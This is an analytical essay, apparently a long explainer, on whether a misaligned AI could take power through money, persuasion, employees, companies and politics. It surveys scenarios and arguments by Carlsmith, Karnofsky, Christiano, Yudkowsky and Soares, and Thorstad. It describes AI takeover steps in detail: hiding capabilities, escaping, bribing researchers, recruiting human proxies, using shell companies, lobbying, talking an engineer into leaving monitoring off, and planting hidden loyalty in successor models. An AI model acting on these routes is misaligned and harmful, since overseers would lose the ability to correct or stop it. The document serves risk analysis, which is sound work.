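# Could a misaligned AI take power through money, persuasion, employees, companies and politics?

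## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The claim is that an AI could gain lasting power over people by earning money, persuading, hiring, acting through companies and influencing governments, which are the means people already use on each other. In its simplest form, the claim is that an AI that controls money can pay people to do whatever it physically cannot. Many accounts of AI catastrophe involve weapons, with an AI system, or a person using one, making a pathogen or bringing down a power grid, but this one does not require them.

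Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say an AI could get outside help by paying, blackmailing or tricking users, or just by asking them. They compare this to crime bosses who ran their businesses from prison. *Memetic Judo #2*, a forum post that lists ways for a bodiless AI to act on the world, makes a similar comparison with a dictator, who also gets other people to do nearly everything. These comparisons answer the objection that software has no hands, but they don't show much more than that, because the crime boss went to prison with a reputation and loyal followers, and an AI would have to acquire both.

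Yudkowsky and Soares also point to two small real cases. A language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot model prone to flattering its users, many of them demanded it back. Yudkowsky and Soares say neither model was trying to cause these results, so the cases are evidence that people act on what AI systems tell them and grow attached to them, but directing people towards a chosen goal for months is much harder.

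### The five routes

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, listed the mechanisms by which an AI might gain power. His list includes hacking, computing hardware and weapons. The mechanisms that require neither hacking nor weapons fall into five routes.

The first is money. An AI agent (an AI system that carries out many-step tasks by itself, using tools such as email, a browser or a payment card) might sell a software service and keep the revenue in an account it controls. Carlsmith also mentions theft, investment and influence over rich people. He adds that how much money a system could get depends on where it starts and how much competition it faces.

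An AI can use persuasion before it has any money. It might spend some weeks convincing an engineer that a monitoring tool is faulty and should stay off, or talk a sympathetic user into a loan. Employment is more dependable because people will work for wages even if they have no sympathy for the employer. For example, an AI could advertise a job and pay a courier to collect a parcel, and the courier may never learn who gave the order.

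Legal entities are companies, trusts and similar bodies that can legally own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI could pay someone to register a company and then rent servers and an office in the company's name. Carlsmith mentions shell companies only as a way to hide, but a company also keeps holding assets after any particular employee leaves. The last route is political influence. The same company might hire a lobbyist to weaken a rule that would require firms to prove that a human approves their payments. Carlsmith's examples include lobbying, backing candidates and blocking the enforcement of laws.

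Each route makes the others easier. An AI with money can pay staff, staff can register companies, and a company makes wages and bank transfers look ordinary. Lobbying loosens the checks on all of this, and persuasion helps with every step. Strength in one route can also make up for weakness in another. A commenter under *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 forum discussion of one chapter of a book on AI, suggested that an AI with plenty of funds and no more than human social skill could probably recruit AI researchers to its cause, while an AI without funds would need extraordinary manipulation to do so. Combining routes also adds to the risk of exposure, because every employee is a possible witness and companies and payments leave records.

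### Misalignment, power and consent

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. An AI that pursues the intended goal incompetently is not misaligned. If a trading system buys the wrong share while trying to make money for its owner, Carlsmith would say it failed at the right task. Misalignment is closer to an employee stealing from the firm. Carlsmith concedes that "intended" is vague and that bad objectives will sometimes be hard to distinguish from other faults.

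An AI seeks power when it tries to gain resources, influence or freedom of action because they help with almost any further goal. Most misaligned behaviour does not threaten anyone's control of society. Carlsmith imagines an AI running an electrical grid that, during certain storms, sends power to one town and neglects another. This may seriously harm people, but the AI is not trying to extend its control of the grid or stop engineers from removing it. The argument that misaligned AIs would tend to seek power is called instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent's goal, having more options makes it more likely that one of them is good, so an agent that plans ahead and understands its situation has a reason to gain more options. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the argument to an AI that manages a company's supply chain, and stresses that the AI would not need a human-like desire for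 dominance to seek power.

In a much-cited small demonstration, OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded them only for staying out of sight or for seeing the other team, but they learned to take control of the blocks and ramps because the team that held them tended to win.

Disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's ability to decide how their societies work. People may survive it. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), cases in which nobody can regain control of an AI need not end in extinction, but may instead leave humanity completely and permanently marginalized. Official documents more often use the term "loss of control". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines this as humans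 losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists power-seeking as a possible cause.

That definition does not quite fit the institutional route, which is a path to disempowerment through money, persuasion, employment, legal entities or political influence, without the AI using weapons. Suppose an AI runs a profitable company with the approval of its directors. An engineer could shut the AI down at any time, but the directors, the staff and the politicians who depend on the company might all prefer that the engineer did not.

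The route depends on other people, so nearly every step needs somebody's consent. A gatekeeper is a person or body whose consent a step needs, such as a bank, a registrar, an employer or an editor. A chokepoint is a step that every version of a plan must pass through and that defenders can guard. The standard example is getting the fissile material for a nuclear bomb. A bank is a gatekeeper, but it is a chokepoint only if no other bank or way of paying would work. It is an open question whether the institutional route has any chokepoints. Gatekeepers can also fail through capture, in which an institution keeps its form but serves an outside party's aims. For example, a captured regulator may still hold hearings and publish rules, but the rules are the ones the regulated firm asked for.

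### A planning AI, a drift, and people who use AI

Writers on AI risk often conflate three stories that share most of these terms. In the first, a misaligned AI plans to gain power and uses institutions to get it. In the second, called gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any AI planning it. In the third, a group of people uses obedient AI to seize power, for instance in a coup.

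For example, suppose a bank hands its lending decisions to an AI, and ten years later nobody there can take them back. Perhaps the AI steered credit towards borrowers who would protect its position. Perhaps every bank dismissed its loan officers because software was cheaper, and lost their knowledge. Or perhaps the chief executive used the system to make himself impossible to remove. These cases might look the same to an outsider, but they need very different remedies. Inspecting the AI's goals would help if the AI had planned the outcome, but would reveal no problem if competition had caused it.

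The stories correspond roughly to a common division of AI risks into misalignment, structural risks and misuse, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes from Rohin Shah and colleagues. The paper also argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption can be enough. That is a good reason to treat the drift separately from the plan. The claim about money, persuasion, staff, companies and politics is about an AI that plans. The drift and the human seizure of power are useful comparisons because they show what institutions do under similar pressure when no AI is scheming.

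### Where the idea comes from

Early public discussion of AI risk paid more attention to how intelligent an AI might become than to practical ways it could get what it wanted, such as paying people. Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel interviewed researchers about AI risk for an online community. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) preserves his latest set of questions. They cover when human-level AI will arrive, whether it could rewrite itself into something vastly more capable, and how likely extinction is, but not how an AI would get its way.

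Forum commenters did discuss that, probably in the same years. One argued that earning money would serve an AI at least as well as breaking into computers. Another imagined a rogue AI with a large bank account, perhaps filled by insider trading, that hires human proxies to buy equipment and build things, accumulates influence, and one day turns on everybody. This is a small-scale example of the institutional route, but the commenter considered it interesting science fiction, because an AI able to do all this without a mistake was a very long way off and the real world is too messy for such long plans. If it were a worry, the commenter would look for defences that would be useful anyway, such as better financial auditing. A third participant doubted that money was so easy to use, arguing that nobody could build a new Intel or Apple in a few years behind fake identities without the AI's creators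 noticing, and that an AI cannot lie if its algorithms are open to inspection.

The point about time and attention is still persuasive, but the point about inspection is now less so. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), methods that monitor a model's internal computation for signs of deception are still not robust or reliable.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes money and persuasion in a general theory of AI takeover. *Superintelligence 8* summarises the relevant chapter, in which Bostrom names six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI bent on taking control. Social manipulation would help it escape human control and win support, and economic productivity would make money to spend on the takeover. The other four are intelligence amplification, strategy, hacking and technology research. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds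 the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. In the takeover Bostrom sketches, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and finally acts in the open, perhaps by killing people at the outset. It would mostly use money and persuasion before that last stage.

In a review quoted in the same summary, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis pointed out that the much larger growth in brains before humans evolved had no such effect, and that a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not correspondingly more powerful. The objection applies in a practical way to the institutional route, because even a very intelligent system can't earn money until somebody opens an account or signs a contract.

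The readers of 2014 also had an early argument about whether institutions would resist. One worried about a trading AI that ended up owning a very large share of the world's assets. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before accepting that, and people who wanted shares would have to come to the trading floor and sign paper. Later writers relaxed Bostrom's assumption of a single overwhelming mind. For example, Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with only human-level ability could defeat humanity if their numbers and resources came to rival ours.

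### What would have to be shown

Carlsmith set out his concern as six premises, each conditional on those before it. The first two are that people can build AI systems that plan and understand power, and that they have strong incentives to do so. The third is that systems that would never seek power against their designers' intentions are much harder to build than attractive ones that would. The fourth is that some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars in damage. The fifth is that the problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered, and the sixth is that this is an existential catastrophe. In 2021 he estimated the probability of all six being true by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable. It covers every means of taking power, including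 weapons, so it is not an estimate for the institutional route alone.

To defend the claim for that route on its own, someone must show four things, and failing to show any one of them defeats the claim.

**An AI could gain such influence.** Carlsmith says that the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it is "non-trivial", since success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on the AI's ability. Developers do not usually list this kind of influence as a separate danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a table of the risks covered in twelve companies' safety frameworks, and the headings are mostly weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google, NVIDIA and G42 include manipulation in some form, but no heading mentions earning money or acting through companies.

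**The claim says that a misaligned AI would try to take power.** This part concerns propensity, which is what a system tends to do without being asked, rather than capability, which is what it can do. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong and the empirical evidence weak, with some demonstrations in toy environments and no convincing example from the real world. That review predates most of today's AI agents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) still finds the theoretical case central to the literature. In that literature, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that the danger comes from misalignment combined with self-preservation, which helps a system pursue its other goals.

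**Institutions would not stop it.** Carlsmith calls stopping the AI "correction", and he thinks correction may well succeed. It is easy when a laboratory notices that its AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, and hard once the AI has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. An AI with a business would fall between these cases, because it would be easy enough to find but its customers and employees would stand to lose if the business closed.

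**The result would last.** An AI that grew rich but lost everything in court two years later would not have disempowered anyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its classification on whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Only the impossible cases clearly meet this condition, because people could still regain control in the others, though a society might put that off for so long that the difference stops mattering.

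Persuasion experiments and field trials of AI managers provide evidence about whether an AI could gain influence. Incidents and pre-deployment tests provide evidence about whether it would try. Company law, audits of identity checks and the history of captured institutions help in judging whether anyone would stop it and whether any power it gained would last. On all four questions, published scenarios and expert surveys offer arguments and judgements where nobody has measurements.

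## Published scenarios of takeover through money, staff and influence

Most published scenarios of AI takeover include steps in which the AI earns money, recruits people or gains political influence. Usually these steps only prepare for the ending, in which the AI kills people or defeats them militarily. The scenarios are therefore more informative about how an AI might begin a takeover than about how it could gain lasting power through institutions alone.

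### How much depends on force

The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends heavily on force. In the summary given by SuperSummary's study guide, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which hides its abilities and escapes once business customers are running copies of it. The copies then spend about two months gathering resources. They do remote freelance work, befriend isolated people, act through human go-betweens, influence lobbyists and bribe researchers. Each of these steps needs someone's cooperation, such as a manager who hires the freelancer or a researcher who takes the bribe, although that person may not know who is asking.

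Sable then causes a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity within six months. Institutions still matter at this stage, because people devote all the world's AI chips to running copies of Sable in the hope of finding cures, and the loss of so many workers ends resistance to automation. Without the pandemic, Sable would be a rich criminal network with some political influence, far from controlling the world.

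Yudkowsky and Soares present the details of their story as illustrations and predict only the ending. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that if people secured the DNA laboratories, a superintelligence would find another route, perhaps by starting a cult or religion. On this view the institutional steps are interchangeable, so evidence that one of them would fail does little to weaken the story. But the argument then depends almost entirely on how capable the AI is.

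*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives institutions a much larger role. It describes AI systems that seek influence and at first get it by being useful. They provide services that make money for their owners, give policy advice that seems reasonable, and try to make people happy. People give them influence through ordinary acts, such as buying a product, following advice, or letting software take over part of a police force or a government office, and nobody has to take a bribe.

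Christiano describes two main endings. In one, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off a series of failures in automated systems, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they now expect to gain more from the aftermath than from continuing to behave well. In the other, there is no visible catastrophe, but leaders discover that they no longer control the institutions they nominally run. For example, a general gives an order and the automated army ignores it. He says that similar "bloodless revolutions" are possible if the systems operate legally or by manipulation. This is the purest version of the institutional route, but he gives it only one sentence and no worked example.

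A commenter under the post objected that even these endings involve more force than readers notice. The commenter argued that any effective army would be robotic by then, so AIs that controlled it could simply take what they wanted. Another commenter proposed a more commercial version, in which AI-run companies merge because AIs coordinate more easily than people do. Some governments might forbid the mergers, but others would allow them for the sake of growth. Eventually one AI would run a whole economy and could turn on everyone else. The crucial human act in this version is a government's decision to allow the mergers.

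A scenario from an AI safety forum relies mainly on persuasion. The AI can change opinions on a large scale but would probably be caught if it tried to seize factories or weapons. It runs in only a few data centres, so people could switch it off. The AI builds a movement around itself, and its owner tolerates this because the messages keep users engaged. Later its followers run successful businesses and gain political representation, and governments hesitate to switch off the AI because doing so would hurt so many people. The AI waits until then to direct human workers to build machines that it controls.

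This scenario requires less violence than the others, though fear that the followers would react violently helps protect the AI. It also requires a long period in which AI can lead a mass movement but cannot take over more directly. If that period were short, or if many rival AIs existed, some AI would probably try a faster method first.

### Karnofsky's scenario step by step

Holden Karnofsky's scenario on his blog, Cold Takes, is the easiest to analyze because he states many of its assumptions. He defines "defeat" as AIs killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, and says that subtle manipulation would not count. He also assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and leaves the reasons for later.

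First, a company trains an AI that can do roughly any work a person can do remotely, then runs a huge number of copies. Karnofsky supposes that training takes about 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time, so the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for a year each. This estimate assumes that training takes vastly more computation than running a copy. If running a copy took a hundred times as much computation, there would be about three million copies, many times the workforce of a large company but too few to rival humanity.

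Next, businesses put the AIs to work throughout the economy, including in high-level decisions. Karnofsky expects some AIs to be caught misbehaving but assumes the world will keep using them. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by AI Futures Project, the group that also published the scenario "AI 2027", disputes others' prediction that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. It gives the example of Grok, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owner withdrew it only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. This is good evidence that a chatbot can stay in use after a scandal, but a bank deciding whether to let an AI approve payments has much more to lose from an error.

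While their numbers grow, the AIs mostly behave well and wait for a chance to act together. For this to work, they must share a goal or be able to make deals, and none of them can expose the others. Karnofsky says little about how they would coordinate, except that they could email each other. Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt that coordination would be easy. Developers might monitor communication even between copies of one model, and each copy might want power for itself. AIs from companies with different training methods are also less likely to be misaligned at the same time.

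The developers' staff would also have to miss what was happening. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives one reason they might. People now often have to understand an AI system quite well to deploy it, but AI may take over the work of understanding it too.

The AIs then need somewhere to run that people can't easily shut down, and this step depends most on institutions. Karnofsky imagines that the AIs recruit human allies by deception, threats or promises of good treatment later, and that the allies rent servers and buy property. Because the property officially belongs to people, the authorities may find it hard to recognise the danger. The AIs might instead deceive the company that runs them, so that its servers seem to be doing profitable work. The version with human allies depends on enough people agreeing, none of them going to the police, and nobody looking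 closely at who benefits from the property.

Once the AIs have such a base, they expand it with the money they earn. Karnofsky assumes that they earn much more than they spend, and that governments hesitate to attack because the scale of the threat is unclear and the base can do some damage in return. He compares the base to a small country that larger ones leave alone.

In the last step, the AIs develop weapons, build or take over military equipment, and use it to overpower everyone else. If this step is impossible, the scenario ends with a wealthy organisation that is secretly managed by AIs and has some human partners. Such an organisation could be very harmful, but Karnofsky doesn't argue that it would permanently control anyone.

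### When seeking power is rational

These scenarios describe how an AI could take over, and mostly assume that it would want to. Carlsmith examines the motive in a later essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, where he says his earlier work left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. He argues that whether an AI would seek power depends on how all its reasons for and against doing so add up, not just on whether power would be useful to it.

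He begins with conditions on how the AI works. It must be able to make and compare plans, its behaviour in the case at hand must follow from such a plan, and it must stick to the plan long enough to carry it out. It must also consider plans that involve seizing power. The next conditions concern what the AI wants. It must care at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, and over a period long enough to get power and use it. An AI that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes has no time to benefit from a takeover.

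Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that meet most of these conditions, because a good assistant or employee meets them too. He is less sure about a long time horizon, since many useful tasks are short, but somebody will want an AI that can help a company grow over five years. A long horizon matters especially for the institutional route, where gaining a reputation or changing a law may take years.

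Finally, the AI must prefer seeking power to its best alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee who considers stealing $10 million from her company by hacking its payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, after which she would have to live abroad under another name. Her decision depends on how satisfied she is with her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

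In symbols, she steals if

pS + (1 − p)F > N,

where p is her estimate of the chance of success, S is the value of succeeding after subtracting what she dislikes about the way there, F is the value of failing, and N is the value of carrying on as normal. Suppose N is 0, S is 10 and F is −30. At even odds the left side is −10, so she keeps her job. She would steal only if she thought her chance of success was above 75 per cent.

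Carlsmith's main criticism of the classic arguments for AI risk is that they tend to assume an AI so powerful that it could take over the world very easily and by many different paths. If success is nearly certain, the fear of failure hardly matters. If there are many paths, the AI can probably find one that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do. The AI then only has to value having taken over slightly more than its best alternative, and a weak form of instrumental convergence is enough for that. Without the assumption of such power, one has to examine the AI's actual options and motives in detail, which the classic arguments rarely do.

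Takeover would be far from easy for an AI that depended on banks, employees and voters. Its success would be uncertain, and many of the available methods would involve lying or bribery, so even a moderate reluctance to lie or bribe could stop it.

The early steps of gaining power through money and influence may carry very little risk for an AI. An AI that earns money for its owner and gives good advice is doing what a loyal AI would do, and it loses nothing if it never gets a chance to seize power. It can delay any attempt until its odds are good. The influence-seeking systems Christiano describes behave roughly this way. However, while the AI waits, its developers may retrain or replace it.

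### Promoting values in the open

An AI with unusual goals may also have better options than a secret bid for power. An online forum contributor imagined an AI that wants the world to contain more red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a logo, invent a slang word or write articles. If it talked to billions of people every day, it could also mention the stripes whenever they were relevant. An AI that is more capable than a person but can't take over the world might achieve more this way, on average, than by staying silent and hoping for total power later. People's tastes change a lot anyway, and gaining 1 per cent of the world's influence could be worth about 1 per cent as much as gaining all of it.

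If this is right, misaligned AIs should show themselves fairly early, because they would campaign rather than hide. Another participant replied that developers would train such behaviour away once they saw it. Only AIs that hid their unusual goals would then keep them, and such an AI would probably have either almost no power or a great deal. Training might also remove only the persuasion that developers can recognise and leave subtler persuasion in place.

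In Carlsmith's terms, letting an AI openly promote its goals raises N, the value of its best alternative to takeover. Training against this behaviour lowers N again unless it also changes the AI's goals. This suggests that stopping the behaviour without changing the goals could make secrecy more attractive. It doesn't follow that developers should let an AI campaign for its own goals, since persuading billions of people could itself be a way to gain power over them.

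One participant in the same discussion pointed out that earning income and buying property is the normal way to control a small part of the world, and that very capable AIs might end up with nearly all the world's wealth through trade, without stealing anything. Taking the rest by force might not be worthwhile. Others thought the AIs would take it anyway, because people with even a tiny share might find a way to use it against them. If the first view is right, people could lose most of their influence without the violence that ends the other scenarios.

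### Whether instrumental convergence is strong enough

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not support the conclusion that AIs will disempower humanity. He distinguishes three claims that writers often conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second, which is stronger, is that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue power. The argument for catastrophe depends on a third, still stronger claim, that these agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

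Thorstad says that money would be useful to him, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Anyone making the strongest claim has to show that AIs will care so little about such things that they would find it acceptable to disempower everyone to gain power.

The usual informal argument is that AIs will be misaligned because developers may reward the wrong thing or training may produce goals that work badly in new situations. One system trained to open chests with keys, for example, also learned to value collecting keys for its own sake. Thorstad accepts that such failures will happen, but points out that an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is also misaligned without being dangerous. He thinks that advanced systems with broad training will make less extreme mistakes than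 simple ones do, and that no known example comes close to the indifference a catastrophe would require.

Thorstad supports this with a test of GPT-4o. He asked it to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about motives, because a model can identify the right answer without being motivated to act on it. Thorstad himself points out that a system planning to disempower people would not reveal its plan to them.

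He also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues from 2021. In their model an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the total reward the agent can get from s by acting as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to the future. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power is therefore the agent's average ability to get future reward across those possible rewards.

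Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options has at least as much power under most ways of rearranging the rewards. In a simple case, an agent can shut down permanently or settle in one of three other states. If each of these four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, a far-sighted agent will avoid shutdown three times out of four.

Thorstad first objects that avoiding shutdown is very different from trying to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but they don't prove it. Power in their sense just means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which could include helping people.

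He also objects with a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which developers add ten harmless states where the agent counts sheep forever. Ten of the fourteen final states are then in Dreamland, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there and leave people alone. If a sensible agent would see that counting sheep forever is much like being switched off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

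His deepest objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards doesn't tell us much about the rewards it will actually have. There are far more ways to harm an old lady who is trying to cross a road than to help her, but a decent person doesn't want to help her by luck. That desire depends on how the person learned their values, and the theorem includes no model of learning.

The best replies come from Carlsmith and *What failure looks like*, although neither addresses Thorstad's paper. Carlsmith shows that an AI need not want power very much to take it if it can do so very easily. But this doesn't fully answer the bank example. An AI that is certain to succeed need not fear failure, and one with a choice of methods may be able to avoid lying or violence, but people lose control of their future whichever method it uses. If the AI minds that outcome enough, it will not take over even when it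 easily could. Carlsmith's argument therefore works for AIs that are nearly indifferent to whether people stay in control, and Thorstad is asking for a reason to expect such AIs.

Christiano suggests that training could produce an AI that wants influence, because training rewards good performance and such an AI would perform well to gain influence. Developers who select for good behaviour can't easily distinguish this AI from one that shares their aims. Broad training and moral knowledge do not solve this problem, since both kinds of AI would have them. But Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He also notes that training changes systems gradually, so an AI might acquire roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to fake them.

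Thorstad is right that these arguments don't establish that a wide range of AIs would seek catastrophic power. But they do give a reason to take the possibility seriously, and Carlsmith's 2021 argument requires only that some deployed systems seek power. The number of such systems matters a great deal if they have to gain power through institutions. An AI that could defeat everyone alone would be dangerous even if it were the only one seeking power, but one that had to work through companies and governments would deal at every step with people using other AIs, and those AIs could help expose it if most of them were loyal.

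## Arguments over whether institutions would resist or absorb an AI

An AI that works through companies and governments depends on people who could refuse to help it. Some writers expect refusals to matter less over time, because institutions will come to need AI more than they need people. Others expect people to keep control of important decisions, or expect rival AIs to block any AI that tries to take power. Still others think an AI could become enormously rich within the law, and so would have no reason to overthrow anyone.

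### Why institutions might stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case that institutions would absorb an AI. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, but more because institutions can't run without people. A strike, for example, works because it stops the factory. In the United States, payments for labour have been about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent, so companies have needed people both to make things and to buy them.

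If AI does the work, strikes no longer stop production, and people who earn no wages have little to spend. Governments could also come to depend less on their citizens. They have educated them and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, and the officers may refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated police force might never refuse, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies would lose little revenue if its citizens stopped working.

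The nearest existing example is a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and often pays less attention to its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. The comparison only partly supports Kulveit and colleagues. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a society that builds strong institutions in time may be able to keep them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, likewise argues that governments should pass such a tax early, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens.

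Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. Beliefs and customs have always depended on people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined every community that held it tended to die out. AIs that write, recommend and exchange ideas among themselves could keep such a belief going. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point of the whole process, since culture is where people form the values they bring to politics and business. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have already shifted elections, but the only work it cites for this is from 2014, so the claim needs better support.

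Competition would drive much of the shift toward letting AIs make decisions. Suppose a wholesaler requires a manager to approve every order, while its rival lets an AI place orders at once. If the AI is good enough, the rival will sell more cheaply, and the wholesaler must copy it or lose customers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that this pressure would begin before AIs compete with people directly, because teams of people and AI would first outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams let the AI make the value judgements, the work could drift away from what they care about while they were still employed.

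One objection is that the state can restrain companies and voters can restrain the state. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the connections between companies, states and voters can also do damage, as when tobacco companies used their money to influence politicians and public opinion. Relying on one institution to correct another can also weaken it. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people can eat, but they now depend on the government and it no longer depends on them. This argument shows that the checks could fail, not that they would. Governments have often stopped firms from doing profitable things that competition encouraged, such as employing children. Competition between countries is harder to restrain because no government has authority over all of them.

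The argument also depends on AI improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says that accounts of gradual disempowerment share this assumption of uninterrupted progress. If progress stopped for a decade while AI still needed people to work alongside it, people would keep much of their bargaining power and have time to change the law.

Gradual disempowerment does not require an AI that plans to take power, but it would make taking power easier for an AI that did. Companies would already have given the AI access to accounts and authority to hire, and the managers who might have questioned its decisions would have left. It would still have to avoid being stopped by the other AIs doing similar work.

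### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of these groups can refuse. The 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster way to lose this protection, in which AI replaces these groups with a workforce that obeys a single person.

The report is mainly about people who already hold power, such as a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company. They might take more by openly deploying AIs that obey only them, or by keeping the most capable systems for themselves and using them to plan. They might also give AIs a hidden loyalty, which would spread because each generation of AI helps to build the next. In the report's fictional example, the head of a US government AI project replaces his researchers with AIs that answer to him. He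 has them build secret loyalty into every later system, including the army's, and eventually orders combat robots to surround the White House.

Davidson and his co-authors say that their scenarios mostly carry over to a takeover by AI itself. This is plausible for the workforce, since a misaligned AI might staff an organisation with copies of itself or, if its developer asked it to help train the next model, make that model loyal to it. But an AI starts without an office that would let it lawfully command the army, as a president can, or dismiss staff who object, as a chief executive can. It must persuade someone who holds such an office to delegate authority, or act in that person's name. Its developer could also retrain or delete it before it took power. Once in power, though, it might be harder to remove than a dictator, because it wouldn't grow old or need an heir.

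A human coup could give an AI the authority it lacks. In a discussion of the report, one participant pointed out that a leader who uses AIs to seize power has to trust them, because most people would oppose the plan and so couldn't help supervise the AIs. If the AIs then handed power to the leader, the participant would see that as a sign of loyalty. Others were less reassured, because misaligned AIs might let the leader believe he was in charge for as long as a human figurehead was convenient, for example in dealing with other countries.

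### Intelligence without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, as Ernest Davis does in his review of Bostrom. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment and argue that talk of superintelligence obscures this distinction. In passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they reject the idea that advanced AI will make human labour superfluous. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing share of human work to consist of directing and controlling AI.

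Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Before a new model affects society, somebody has to turn it into a product, users have to learn it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

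Another of their examples supports both sides. Hardly anyone was using ChatGPT's "thinking" models nearly a year after they appeared, which supports the idea that people adopt AI slowly. But use rose dramatically when OpenAI introduced a feature that chose the model automatically. A company that supplies AI to banks or ministries could also speed up adoption by changing its product.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) think forecasters underrate institutions. In *AI as Social Technology*, they criticise writing about advanced AI that assumes the technology will simply dissolve institutions.

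The usual answer is that an AI doesn't need power of its own if people who have power keep letting it decide for them. A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, reports that Narayanan himself imagines chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI. Such an executive could still overrule the AI. But if she hasn't made those decisions herself for years, she may not know enough to do so, and she may be afraid to if her competitors also follow AI advice.

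Narayanan and Kapoor think it isn't especially hard for people to control AIs without first giving them the right goals. They also say their thesis is as much a prescription as a prediction, so they would presumably want the executive's firm to keep enough expertise to overrule its AI. But people would then have to build and pay for this resistance, and a firm under pressure from its rivals may decide not to.

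*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. That seems logically right, since a factory that switched to AI over twenty years might end up needing no workers, unlike one that switched to electricity over the same period.

### Whether rival AIs would block a bid for power

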